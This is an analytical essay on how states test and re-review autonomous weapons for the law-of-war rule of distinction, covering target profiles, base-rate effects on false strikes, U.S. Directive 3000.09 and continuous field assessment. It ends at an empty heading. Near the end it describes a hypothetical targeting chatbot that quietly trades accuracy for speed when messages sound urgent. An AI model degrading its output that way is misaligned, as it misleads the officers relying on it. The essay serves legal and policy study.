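# Checking that autonomous weapons still tell civilians from lawful targets when conditions change

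## What the law requires, and how conditions come to differ from the tests

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Such weapons predate the current interest in artificial intelligence. The American Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship, entered service in 1980. The Israeli Harpy circles over an area, searches for emissions from air-defence radars and dives onto a radar when it finds a match. Armed forces have so far used them mostly against plainly military objects, in places with few civilians. The international lawyer Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, expects machine learning and better sensors to bring them into more varied surroundings and against a wider set of targets.

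The law of war's rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants, civilians who are directly taking part in hostilities, and military objectives. A state that acquires a new weapon is supposed to conduct a legal review of whether it can use the weapon lawfully, and it relies on tests to do so. Each test takes place on particular ground, in a particular season, with particular vehicles and a certain number of civilians present. The weapon's operating envelope is the set of conditions for which the state has tested and approved it. Wars then move to other ground and other seasons, where it is hard to know whether the weapon still tells civilians from lawful targets, partly because nobody ever learns what many of the objects it encounters really were. Some people would rely on review before use and new tests after changes, others on assessment throughout the weapon's service, and others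 would allow use only where somebody can verify compliance.

No treaty yet deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had discussed the subject for more than ten years when, in November 2026, they gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. For now, the general rules on attacks apply to autonomous weapons as they do to artillery.

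### The rules on distinction and precaution

The main written source is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. By June 2025, 175 states had ratified it, according to the encyclopedia entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, home of the Phalanx, signed but never ratified it, and Israel, home of the Harpy, did not sign, so neither is a party. Both still have a duty to verify targets, which Sari counts as customary international law, binding on states whatever treaties they have joined.

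Under the basic rule in Article 48, the parties to a conflict must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and must direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 52(2) sets a two-part test for when an object is a military objective. By its nature, location, purpose or use, the object must make an effective contribution to military action, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank meets this test by its nature almost anywhere, but some objects meet it only for a time. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, gives the examples of a hotel that temporarily houses troops and a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross.

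Article 51(4) prohibits indiscriminate attacks. These include attacks not directed at a specific military objective, and attacks with a weapon that its users cannot direct at one or whose effects they cannot limit as the Protocol requires. The article therefore covers what a weapon can do as well as what its user aims at. A recogniser, the software that sorts what the sensors detect into targets and everything else, may be good enough to direct a weapon at military vehicles in one place but not in another.

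Two presumptions apply when the attacker is unsure. Article 50(1) requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. Article 52(3) covers only objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house, a school or a place of worship, and requires the attacker to presume that nobody is using them for military action. It would presumably cover a farm tractor. It would not cover an army truck carrying civilians, though Article 50(1) still protects the people inside.

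Neither article specifies how much doubt is enough, and states disagree. According to Sari, the United Kingdom gives the benefit of the doubt only where the doubt is substantial. Norway permits an attack when the target is more likely than not to be lawful, France and Spain require reasonable certainty, and the United States requires a good-faith belief based on more than speculation. Sari thinks the search for a single threshold is misguided, because the certainty an attacker needs depends on the military advantage at stake and the harm a mistake would do.

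To put distinction into practice, Article 57 obliges the people who plan an attack or order it to take every feasible step to check that its targets are military objectives and that the Protocol does not otherwise protect them. Article 57(2)(b) requires them to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the objective is not military, that it enjoys special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, taking into account humanitarian and military considerations. The states that drafted the Protocol rejected stricter wording that would have required attackers to *ensure* that they had identified military objectives, and Sari concludes that verification is a duty of conduct and not of result. So an attacker who takes every feasible step but still hits a civilian vehicle has not broken this rule. Firing without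 checking does break it, even if the object turns out to be a tank.

Verification also applies to the particular thing about to be struck. In Sari's example, knowing that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives doesn't help establish whether the object in front of the sensor is a rocket launcher or a lorry. The Yugoslavia tribunal reasoned similarly in the case of Dragomir Milošević, when it refused to judge the lawfulness of attacks inside a zone by the character of the whole zone.

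All these duties fall on people, not on the weapon. Lawyers disagree about whether a machine may carry out part of a legal assessment on a person's behalf, but both sides hold the person answerable. Testing an autonomous weapon for distinction therefore means testing whether it lets its users meet their duties in given conditions. Sari divides verification into four steps: gathering information, judging how reliable it is, deciding what the object is in law, and confirming that the object about to be struck is the one these findings apply to. Users of an autonomous weapon make the legal decision before launch, for a whole category such as "hostile air-defence radars". The weapon does much of the rest after launch, one object at a time. Nobody reconsiders the legal decision for the individual object unless the users have arranged for someone to watch.

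### Target profiles, and what a test counts

The weapon compares sensor measurements with a target profile, a stored description of the kind of thing it is to attack. The ICRC mentions shape, infrared or radar signature, speed and direction of travel among the features a profile may contain. The sensors measure heat, light, movement or radio emissions, and the weapon strikes when its software finds a close enough match. Someone sets how close the match must be before launch. A stricter setting produces fewer wrong strikes but leaves more real targets unrecognized.

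How strongly a match indicates a lawful target depends on the feature being matched. The Harpy compares radar emissions with a library of known air-defence radars, and the emission is very nearly what makes the object a target. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the Harpy breaks off its attack. The SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb, has a recogniser that learns the look of a target type in advance and matches it to the picture from the bomb's camera. In normal use a pilot still assigns each bomb its target, but Sari takes the technique as the model for a weapon that would search an area on its own. Such a weapon would rely on features like an outline or a warm engine at the rear, which tend to accompany whatever makes a vehicle a military objective but do not themselves make it one. The weapon's reliability therefore depends on how well that association holds.

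To test a recogniser, engineers show it many objects whose identity they already know and count its responses. Flagging a lawful target is a hit, passing over one is a miss, and flagging anything else is a false alarm. The hit rate is the share of lawful targets that the recogniser flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of everything else that it flags. In an autonomous weapon, unless something intervenes, a false alarm ends in a false engagement, which is an attack on a person or object that was not a lawful target. A miss loses the user a military opportunity but harms no civilian, so false alarms matter more for distinction.

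### An invented munition, and the ways its surroundings can change

The weapon and figures in this example are invented. A loitering munition, which circles over an area until it finds something to attack, has a camera, a heat sensor and a single warhead. Its target profile covers tanks, armoured personnel carriers and the armoured trucks in which the enemy moves troops. Its makers tested it in summer, on open grassland, with few civilians present. Half of the vehicles on the range were lawful targets. The recogniser flagged 95% of those and 1% of the civilian vehicles. An army later launches it in winter, near towns where farmers drive tractors and the authorities are evacuating people by truck.

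A shift is any difference between test and use that can change how often the weapon is right. The winter deployment involves several shifts at once, and they reduce its accuracy in different ways.

A shift in appearance changes what the sensors pick up. Snow blurs the outline of a hull, and frozen ground alters the contrast between a warm engine and its background. Crews paint vehicles white and weld cages onto turrets. A supplier may replace the heat sensor with a newer model, which, unlike snow, changes the weapon itself and may call for a new legal review. According to the ICRC, users must also understand how the time of day, the weather and enemy deception affect the sensors. When appearances shift, the two measured rates no longer hold. The munition may miss tanks that it would have found in July or, more worryingly, start to flag tractors as targets.

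When proportions shift, each kind of vehicle looks the same as before, but its share of the total changes. This shift is easier to overlook because the hit rate and the false-alarm rate can both stay exactly as the makers measured them while the weapon becomes far more dangerous to civilians. Suppose that in winter only 2% of the vehicles in the area are lawful targets. The results for 10,000 vehicles in each setting are as follows.

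| | Summer range, 50% lawful targets | Winter towns, 2% lawful targets |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful targets | 5,000 | 200 |
| Civilian vehicles | 5,000 | 9,800 |
| Hits (95% of lawful targets) | 4,750 | 190 |
| False alarms (1% of civilian vehicles) | 50 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 99% | 66% |
| Share of all vehicles sorted correctly | 97% | 98.9% |

About one alarm in a hundred is wrong on the summer range, and about one in three in winter, although the recogniser has not changed. Since the munition strikes at its first alarm, the chance that its one winter strike hits an unlawful target is also about one in three, if it meets vehicles in random order. The last row of the table gives overall accuracy, the share of all vehicles that the recogniser sorts correctly. This is higher in winter because the roads are full of civilian vehicles and the recogniser correctly ignores 99% of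 them. A report that gave only overall accuracy would wrongly suggest that the recogniser performed better in winter.

If h is the hit rate, f the false-alarm rate and p the proportion of lawful targets among the vehicles, the share of alarms that are correct is hp / (hp + f(1 − p)). The ratio of correct to false alarms is h/f multiplied by p/(1 − p). The test gives h/f, which is 95 here. The second factor depends on where the weapon is used, and is 1 on the summer range and 2/98, or 1/49, in winter. To bring winter alarms back to 99% correct with the same hit rate, the makers would have to cut the false-alarm rate by a factor of 49, to about one civilian vehicle in 4,900. At the original false-alarm rate, if lawful targets made up only 0.5% of the traffic, just 32% of alarms would be correct.

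Read literally, Norway's standard on doubt, "more likely than not", would let an attacker act on an alarm that is right 66% of the time. It is hard to see France or Spain accepting the same alarm as reasonable certainty. In practice a commander would have other information too, and could choose a road that civilians have left. But the commander has to know to do so, and testing on the range cannot measure p, because p depends on the road and the day. Somebody has to find it out by reconnaissance.

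The mix of civilian vehicles can also change, and the 1% is an average that depends on it. Suppose the recogniser flags 0.5% of cars and 5.5% of tractors. With nine cars to each tractor, as on the summer range, the average is 1%. With equal numbers it is 3%, and in the winter setting the share of alarms that are right drops from 66% to 39%, even though neither cars nor tractors have become harder to recognise.

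In a shift in meaning, the vehicles look the same and are as numerous as before, but their use has changed. The enemy has retreated and left some of its armoured trucks behind, and the town is using them to carry displaced families. The munition finds one of these trucks and matches it perfectly to the profile. The match identifies the vehicle type correctly but does not satisfy the rule of distinction, because the truck is full of civilians and no longer contributes to anyone's military action. In summer, the testers would have scored the same match as a hit.

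The ICRC describes a weapon that hunts utility trucks used by enemy soldiers and could easily be triggered by similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. It also points out that a civilian vehicle requisitioned to take troops to the front is a military objective only while it is used that way. A target's status can therefore change between launch and strike, and the duty to cancel an attack exists for this situation. The Harpy has a crude form of cancellation, since it calls off its attack if the radar it is targeting stops transmitting. But a truck's outline doesn't change in any comparable way when families climb in. Article 57 requires cancellation once the mistake "becomes apparent", and if nobody is watching, it may not become apparent in time.

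### Why the right answer is often missing

Testers know what every vehicle on the range is because they put it there. They can score each of the weapon's decisions against a reference outcome, which is an independently established right answer. In war, the reference outcome is often missing. Sometimes nobody can safely reach the wreck to identify it. More fundamentally, legal status depends on what an object is for, what people are doing and what they intend, and an image may show none of these.

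Whether a person may lawfully be attacked can depend on intent, as two of the ICRC's examples show. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base remains protected if he means to sell them for his own profit, but if he means to help the other side, he is taking a direct part in hostilities and temporarily loses his protection. Footage of the two cases could be identical. Likewise, a soldier who is laying down a rifle to surrender and one who is about to shoulder it may look much the same once a sensor has reduced them to a few measurements. The problem is milder for objects, but whether a bridge is a military objective by its purpose still depends on the enemy's plans, which the enemy keeps secret.

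Developers usually get round this by asking people to label pictures. A labeller can say with fair confidence that a picture shows a personnel carrier, which gives a reference outcome for testing whether a recogniser can identify vehicle types. How much a good score proves about distinction depends on the target. For tanks and warships, type and legal status nearly coincide. A truck's legal status can change as soon as somebody else starts driving it, and a picture of a person shows very little about whether that person is a lawful target. Distinction is therefore easy to test for the invented munition when the target is a tank and hard when it is a truck, although one test report might give a single hit rate for both.

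A weapon's choice of target can be scored against what the target actually was or against what the attacker could reasonably have believed it was. The law on verification uses reasonable belief. In the case of Radovan Karadžić, as Sari recounts, the appeal judges asked whether the attacker could reasonably have believed, on the information available, that the object was contributing to military action. A strike on a truck that turns out to have been carrying families can therefore be wrong on the facts and still lawful by this test. The facts are the better standard for estimating how often a weapon hits civilians, because the score doesn't improve when the attacker knows less. Reasonable belief matters more for judging the people who launched the weapon. Under that standard, two assessors from states with different rules on doubt might agree on every fact and still score the attack differently.

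Finally, calculating the hit rate and the false-alarm rate requires counting the vehicles the weapon passed over as well as those it flagged. Inspectors could work out what share of the strikes had been right by examining every wreck from the winter campaign. They would also need a record of what the other vehicles on those roads had been to work out what share of the civilian vehicles the munition had flagged, or how many tanks it had missed.

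## The case for review before use and re-testing after changes

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol reads this duty more narrowly than its literal wording, limiting it to the weapon's normal use as reviewers anticipate it at the time of the review. Reviewers need not foresee every misuse, because people can misuse almost any weapon, so a rifle passes review even though a soldier could fire it into a crowd.

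Supporters of review before use apply the same reasoning to autonomous weapons. Reviewers settle what normal use will be, engineers test the weapon under those conditions, and the approval covers only those conditions. Commanders choose where to launch the weapon and are responsible for that choice. When an army wants to use it somewhere else, or the maker changes how it works, the weapon goes back for re-validation, which means showing again that it is fit for its intended use. In the loitering munition example, the army's mistake was to launch the weapon near towns in winter, relying on a summer test on open grassland. The army should first have tested it in snow, among tractors.

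The main advantage of testing on a range is that testers know which objects represent civilians and which represent lawful targets, information that is often missing in war. False alarms there also don't kill anyone. Review before use requires named officials to sign a decision while there is still time to refuse.

### Wood's reading of distinction

In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, the philosopher Wood (2026) makes a legal argument that can support review before use and re-testing after changes. He is answering critics who hold that autonomous weapons cannot reliably tell lawful from unlawful targets, and that using them therefore violates the rule of distinction.

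Wood starts with which weapons the critics are talking about. The usual definition of an autonomous weapon includes ship-defence guns, missiles that home on radar emissions, and some anti-tank and loitering munitions, many of them decades old. A missile that looks only for the emissions of an air-defence radar has little trouble telling civilians from lawful targets, so the critics' claim cannot hold for the whole class. The boundary of the class is also disputed. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that the American definitions need an update. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would extend the class, which Wood already finds too broad, to the software that fuses sensor data and picks targets.

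Wood then argues that distinction governs how people use weapons far more than the weapons themselves. The Protocol doesn't forbid every attack that will harm civilians, and its ban on weapons that nobody can direct at a military objective does not cover one that reliably finds tanks on an empty plain. He says that between regular armies, distinguishing equipment is mostly object recognition, such as telling whether something is a tank. He concedes that an anti-tank weapon may strike heavy construction vehicles if any are nearby. This may make a particular use unlawful, but not the weapon itself. Even that use may be lawful if destroying the armour is vital, no available weapon is more discriminating, and the expected harm is not excessive.

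A strike on a bulldozer may not belong in that calculation, because proportionality concerns the incidental harm from an attack on a military objective, and here the weapon has attacked the bulldozer itself. Wood treats an expected share of such mistakes as one more risk for the commander to weigh. A critic could answer that a commander who expects one strike in three to hit the wrong object has not verified the target.

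His argument also depends on predictability. Wood says that a reliable weapon's mistakes will be fairly predictable too. That holds after a shift in proportions if the commander knows roughly how many of the vehicles on the road are lawful targets. The one-in-three figure for the winter towns was calculated this way. After a shift in appearance, the measured hit rate and false-alarm rate no longer apply, so the commander can't make that calculation until somebody tests the weapon again. Wood's argument therefore defends these weapons only in conditions that somebody has tested, or that closely resemble them.

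On attacks against people, Wood also thinks machines can reliably recognise the accepted signs of surrender, such as dropped weapons and raised hands. Critics object that a machine cannot read intentions, but the Protocol protects a soldier who *clearly expresses* an intention to surrender. As for the wounded, the law judges attackers by the information reasonably available to them, a principle known as the Rendulic Rule after a case tried following the Second World War. A helicopter crew often cannot see that a man in a trench is too badly wounded to fight, and that does not make helicopters unlawful. The comparison is fair on the question of blame, but it gives no estimate of how many wounded men the weapon will attack, and a commander who could have sent infantry has chosen to have less information. Wood also draws these examples from wars between uniformed forces. He discusses separately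 the conflicts in which fighters blend into the population, where a recognition system has no uniform to match.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The United States has not joined the Protocol, but it has made review before use its policy. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the first version of Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The current public text is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It applies to the design, testing, purchase and use of autonomous weapons, but not to mines or cyber capabilities.

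Every system must first go through rigorous hardware and software checks and realistic trials, whichever purchasing route the military uses. The trials must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as anticipated in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must also finish its engagements within the time and area the commander intended, or break off or get the operator's input. The directive gives no figure for sufficient confidence. Its aim is to reduce unintended engagements, meaning strikes on things that commanders or operators did not mean to attack, to "acceptable levels". An unintended engagement is similar to a false engagement but not the same, since an operator can mean to strike an object that is not a lawful target.

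In addition to the testing, three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They review it again before the military fields it, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. Before development, the officials check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to non-targets, that test plans exist, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. Before fielding, they need a completed legal review, test results under realistic conditions, and proof that engineers can reprogram the system quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. They must also confirm that someone is monitoring for changes in the operational environment, the data inputs and the way the weapon is used.

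Some weapons do not need the senior review. One exemption covers supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden attack by striking equipment, and the Phalanx seems to qualify. Another covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. The operator must select particular targets, such as a specific formation of tanks, rather than a model of tank, so the invented munition would need the full review. However, a homing missile that locks on after launch counts as semi-autonomous if its users' tactics make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in view when its seeker switches on. It goes through testing and legal review but not the senior review, though whether it strikes only those targets depends heavily on who else is on the road.

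The U.S. Department of Defense requires a new senior review of a modified version of an approved weapon, before development and again before fielding, if its algorithms, intended missions, intended operational environments, intended target sets, or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what officials approved. The difference must be large enough to take the weapon outside the scope of the earlier approval.

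That wording leaves two gaps. The clause refers to "modified versions" and, in a parallel passage, to a "variant", so it is unclear whether it applies when an army sends an unmodified weapon to a new country. Most of the list also concerns what people intend or expect, so it could miss a change that nobody planned, such as snow when a war the army expected to fight on summer grassland lasts into winter.

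Other provisions partly fill these gaps. Commanders must use the weapon in ways consistent with its testing and approval, which should stop a launch well outside the operating envelope. The service that owns the weapon must also monitor for changes in its design or operational environment that call for more testing. This duty has a lower threshold than the senior review because its text doesn't require a substantial change, and it applies even if nobody has modified the weapon. It leads to more tests, but not necessarily to a new decision by the three officials.

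The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Testing and a separate legal review are still required, but the senior officials no longer check the test results. The waiver therefore removes this check in wartime, when conditions change fastest.

### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The Pentagon does not seem to have published a new text by mid-November, although it may have issued one without announcing it. The provisions described above are from the January 2023 version.

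The memorandum calls for both faster adoption of AI and rigorous testing. It defines reliability as performing without failure "under given conditions", which fits the idea of an operating envelope. Its definition of robustness goes further and includes maintaining a level of performance outside the intended operating conditions. If the new directive adopted that definition, testers would have to look beyond the envelope before approval, which would help if a weapon later faced unexpected winter conditions. But it might also encourage commanders to treat the envelope's limits as optional.

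In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked what would protect American troops and allies if the revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or weakened human judgement over the use of force. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

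The Pentagon recently limited repeat safety reviews in a memorandum on counter-drone weapons, which Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Lawyers should finish a weapon review within ten days of receiving the information they need, and commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use. In November, Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth had issued a corrected version. The memorandum covers only counter-drone systems, many of which are not autonomous weapons, but under its rule anyone who wants to repeat a safety review has to show that the change matters.

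### What the 2025 guidebook adds

The directive requires tests without explaining how to run them. In September 2025 the U.S. Department of Defense's developmental test office published nearly 200 pages of nonbinding guidance, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*. Engineers do developmental testing while they are still building a system, before operational testers try it with troops under combat-like conditions.

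The guidebook's main departure from a single examination before approval is that testing continues throughout a system's life, from early simulation to tests after the military has accepted the system and put it into service. It recommends assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is fit for a stated use, with evidence attached to each step. These make re-validation easier. If the case for the munition depends on the claim that tractors look cooler than tanks to the heat sensor, engineers can see that a new sensor, or a winter when tractors are left idling, invalidates that step. They can then repeat the relevant tests without starting over.

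Other methods help find the limits of the operating envelope. Boundary testing uses software to search for conditions in which performance suddenly changes, such as the depth of snow at which a recogniser begins to confuse trucks with personnel carriers. Task-based certification approves a system for particular tasks, so the munition could be certified against tanks in open country but not against trucks near towns. Runtime assurance adds a monitor that checks the system during operation and can restrict it when it leaves safe limits.

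In the same guidebook, the U.S. Department of Defense lists difficulties that complicate the case for review before use. Requirements for autonomous systems are often poorly defined or untestable. Components whose inner workings nobody can inspect lead to "unknown performance in untested scenarios", and most wars will contain scenarios that nobody tested. The Department also warns that autonomy shifts responsibility for safety from the user towards the designer, developer and tester. Wood's argument centres on the commander's choice of time and place. If the commander can judge that choice only from test reports, much of the responsibility passes to the people who wrote them.

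### Which changes trigger a new review

Article 36 covers "new" weapons and contains no separate trigger for a second review. The ICRC's 2006 *Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods of Warfare* interprets it to mean that a state should review an existing weapon after a modification that alters its function, and a weapon that has already passed a review if it is later modified. It also calls for a review when a state joins a new treaty that may affect the weapon's legality. The United Kingdom, Australia and Belgium are all parties to the Protocol, so the table gives the treaty duty they share. Each decides through its own procedures when a changed weapon counts as new, and those procedures may be stricter than the treaty.

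| Rule | Trigger | Shift in appearance | Shift in proportions | Shift in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, senior review | Substantial difference in a modified weapon's algorithms, missions, environments, target sets or expected countermeasures | Yes, if somebody plans for it and it is large | Only if officials count civilian traffic as part of the environment | Only if the army redefines its target set |
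| US, legal review | Acquisition or modification of the weapon | New sensor yes, snow no | No | No |
| US, additional testing | Change in design or operational environment that calls for more tests | Yes, if somebody notices | Yes, if somebody tracks the traffic | Only if somebody learns of the new use |
| UK, Australia and Belgium, under Article 36 | New weapon, means or method of warfare | Only if the changed weapon counts as new | No | No |
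| ICRC's reading of Article 36 | Modification of the weapon, or a new treaty | New sensor yes, snow no | No | No |

Most of the legal triggers are changes to the weapon, but the worst errors in the winter example came from changes around it. A state could narrow this gap by treating a new way of using the weapon as a new method of warfare, which Article 36 also covers. Sending the munition to hunt trucks among towns might qualify. Displaced families climbing into an abandoned army truck would not, because the state has adopted nothing new. No rule in the table reliably catches that case, and it is hard to see how a review could. To protect those families, either somebody has to check the truck before the strike or the target profile has to exclude trucks.

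### How much change is substantial, and who notices it

Critics can fairly complain that "substantially" has no measure. Two officials could disagree about whether the same winter deployment falls outside the approval, and the one under pressure to field the weapon has a reason to find the difference small. Outsiders cannot learn from past decisions either. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon declined to comment on the review of any particular weapon.

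Supporters can reply that the approval should set the limits. The clause applies when a change takes the weapon outside "the scope of what was previously approved", so a precise approval makes it clear when the clause applies. Suppose the officials had approved the invented munition only where at least nine in ten alarms would be right. At the munition's measured rates, lawful targets would have to make up at least 8.7% of the vehicles. On the winter roads they make up 2%, which is well outside the approved scope, so nobody would have to interpret an adverb to decide whether the clause applies. Officials could set similar limits for snow cover, temperature or the share of tractors in the traffic.

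The arithmetic holds only while the hit rate and false-alarm rate stay as the testers measured them, and officials can set limits only on conditions they have thought of. Somebody also has to choose the figure of nine in ten, which is a judgement about how much error to tolerate. Still, the law of war relies on many terms with no numerical definition, such as "feasible", and here officials could replace most of the vagueness with numbers.

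The other objection, that a new review happens only if somebody notices that conditions have changed, is harder to meet. A fault that the weapon always had but that the tests missed would not trigger one. Supporters can point out that armies know many changes in advance. They know which country they are sending the weapon to, what month it is, and which supplier made the new sensor, so planners could catch these changes with a checklist, without any sophisticated monitoring. A checklist would not catch a new enemy decoy or a town that has started using abandoned trucks. The directive relies on its monitoring duty for those.

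In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on a survey of ten officials, each working on a different Pentagon AI project. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is tiny compared with the more than 300 AI projects under way, not all ten were weapons, and some were at an early stage. But the directive requires a monitoring regime before fielding, so a project whose official does not know whether it will have one still has work to do before then.

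### Who does the testing

Re-validation can take a lot of testing. Suppose the munition's makers say they have cut its false-alarm rate to one civilian vehicle in 4,900, the level at which 99% of winter alarms would be correct. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no false alarm among n vehicles is (1 − f)ⁿ. To get that chance below 5% when f is 1/4,900, testers would have to show the recogniser about 14,700 civilian vehicles without a false alarm. Ten passes by one tractor would not count as ten vehicles. Simulation can supply that many vehicles, but only if simulated tractors produce the same sensor readings as real ones in snow.

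The U.S. Department of Defense gives much of the supervision to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office Congress created in 1983 as an independent check on weapons testing. Under the directive, the office sets standards for trials and for collecting data after fielding, approves test plans for major programmes, and directs further tests when a system changes. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, and ended its contractor support. His memorandum described the functions he was cutting as redundant or non-essential, but the office's duties under the directive were not reduced.

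Expertise is scarce elsewhere too. The Pentagon's Responsible AI division, which helps teach project teams the department's guidelines, had authority to hire ten people in 2023. By February 2026 it had filled three of the posts, KJZZ reports, and the auditors thought it unlikely to fill the rest.

Meanwhile Hegseth is reorganising the work, and on 30 September 2026 he ordered preparations for a new command for autonomous warfare. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* names the Pentagon's portfolio office for unmanned systems as the body to watch for developmental testing, and a joint task force as the one to watch for operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate committee's bill would go further and give a command for robotic and autonomous systems its own operational test authority. This might add capacity and bring testers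 closer to the conditions of use, but the command that wanted to send a weapon to a new theatre would also be the one testing whether the weapon was fit to go there.

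## The case for assessment throughout service

An army may discover in the field a fault in its weapon that testing missed. Most rules on re-review do not apply to such a fault, because neither the weapon nor its surroundings has changed. The legal scholar Kwik (2025) starts from this gap in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*. He accepts that states should test and review a weapon before using it, but he objects that armies then treat whatever goes wrong as an accident, when they could have learned enough from the first few mistakes to prevent the rest.

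### Changes in the weapon and changes in what people know

Kwik distinguishes factual changes from epistemic ones. A factual change is a change to the system or its surroundings, as when a supplier fits a new sensor, snow falls or the enemy adopts a new decoy. An epistemic change occurs when users learn of a fault that was always there. Most re-review clauses, including the broader American one, apply only to factual changes. Belgium's procedure is an exception, since it sends a weapon back to the reviewers when relevant new information appears.

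He expects many discoveries of this kind, because nobody can test a recogniser on everything it might see, and its failures often seem arbitrary to people. In one experiment he cites, researchers laid a grey texture over a picture of a tabby cat, and image classifiers labelled it an elephant. Testers who focus on conditions that people find difficult, such as dusk or camouflage, could easily miss a fault like that.

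The distinction between epistemic shifts and other shifts is not sharp. If a weapon fails on something the testers never showed it, the conditions of use differed from those of the test, as in any other shift. The shift counts as epistemic only because nobody knew that the difference mattered. The distinction is still useful to anyone drafting a rule on when to review a weapon again. A checklist cannot include a difference whose importance nobody has recognised, so the rule also has to require a review when evidence of errors comes in.

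### A month of mistaken strikes

Kwik illustrates this with a hypothetical case. Several platoons use the same model of autonomous drone in one region for a month. The drones kill several local civilians because the recogniser misreads a traditional clothing pattern from a particular camera angle. The testers had included typical regional clothing in their trials but had not found the problem with the angle. Each commander hears of an isolated mistake, attributes it to ordinary equipment failure and carries on. In Kwik's view, nobody has been reckless or even negligent.

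His scheme has one part for the reviewers and another for the troops. The reviewers give provisional approval, stating what they reasonably believe on the evidence so far and expecting to learn more. The review is also longitudinal, continuing after the army adopts the weapon. It is adaptive, so reviewers can revise their findings and have new restrictions take effect without undue delay, and proactive, so they collect data from deployments without waiting for complaints. None of this would have stopped the first mistaken strike, because the reviewers had no sign of the fault and would have approved the drone.

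Monitoring in the field begins with that strike. Platoons use reconnaissance to find out whom the drones hit, and the drones record what they sensed and how they classified it. Each platoon sends its reports to the other platoons and to its superiors.

An invented example shows how much sharing reports can matter. Suppose eight platoons' drones each make an average of one mistaken strike a month, at random, and a commander suspects a pattern after three similar reports. A commander who sees only his own platoon's reports has about an 8% chance of reaching three within the month. If the platoons share all their reports, the third arrives after about 11 days on average. If they all then stopped using the drones near civilians, they would prevent about five of the eight expected strikes. But if half the mistakes go undiscovered, the third report takes more than three weeks on average, and the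 platoons prevent fewer than three strikes.

Kwik thinks identifying the clothing pattern or the angle would take detailed technical analysis, so the reports would probably not do so. The commanders would know only that the drones keep attacking local civilians. He wants them to act on the broadest plausible explanation, that something about the local population confuses the recogniser, and he imagines four responses. Commander A stops using the drone. Commander B sends out extra reconnaissance and launches only if it finds no local civilians. Commander C keeps the drone for defence against counter-attacks where no local civilians are present. Kwik accepts all three. Commander D launches whenever nobody in view is wearing distinctive clothing. Kwik rejects this because D has no evidence that clothing is the cause, and although this guess is nearly right, the next one might be wrong. Commanders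 whose own drones have never made a mistake must act too, since their drones run the same software.

Superior officers who see the combined reports can order restrictions across the region. The reports also go back to the reviewers, who might prohibit the drone's use wherever people commonly wear clothes with distinctive patterns. Kwik expects this review to take longer than the month, so he wants commanders to act without waiting for it.

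The same process could deal with the abandoned army trucks in the earlier example, which the town was using to carry displaced families. Once a single report showed that a strike had hit one of these trucks, commanders could remove trucks from the target profile.

Kwik is stricter in a second hypothetical case, about a chatbot that helps officers choose targets. Its engineers don't know that it sacrifices accuracy for speed when an officer's messages sound urgent. Kwik would retire the chatbot until testers had tried messages that express other emotions, because one hidden trait suggests there may be more. He would only restrict the drone's use, because its fault is rare. But that fault also suggests there may be more. In the next region, something other than clothing might cause errors, and a restriction written around clothing would not prevent them.

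### Revising the approval, and testing for life

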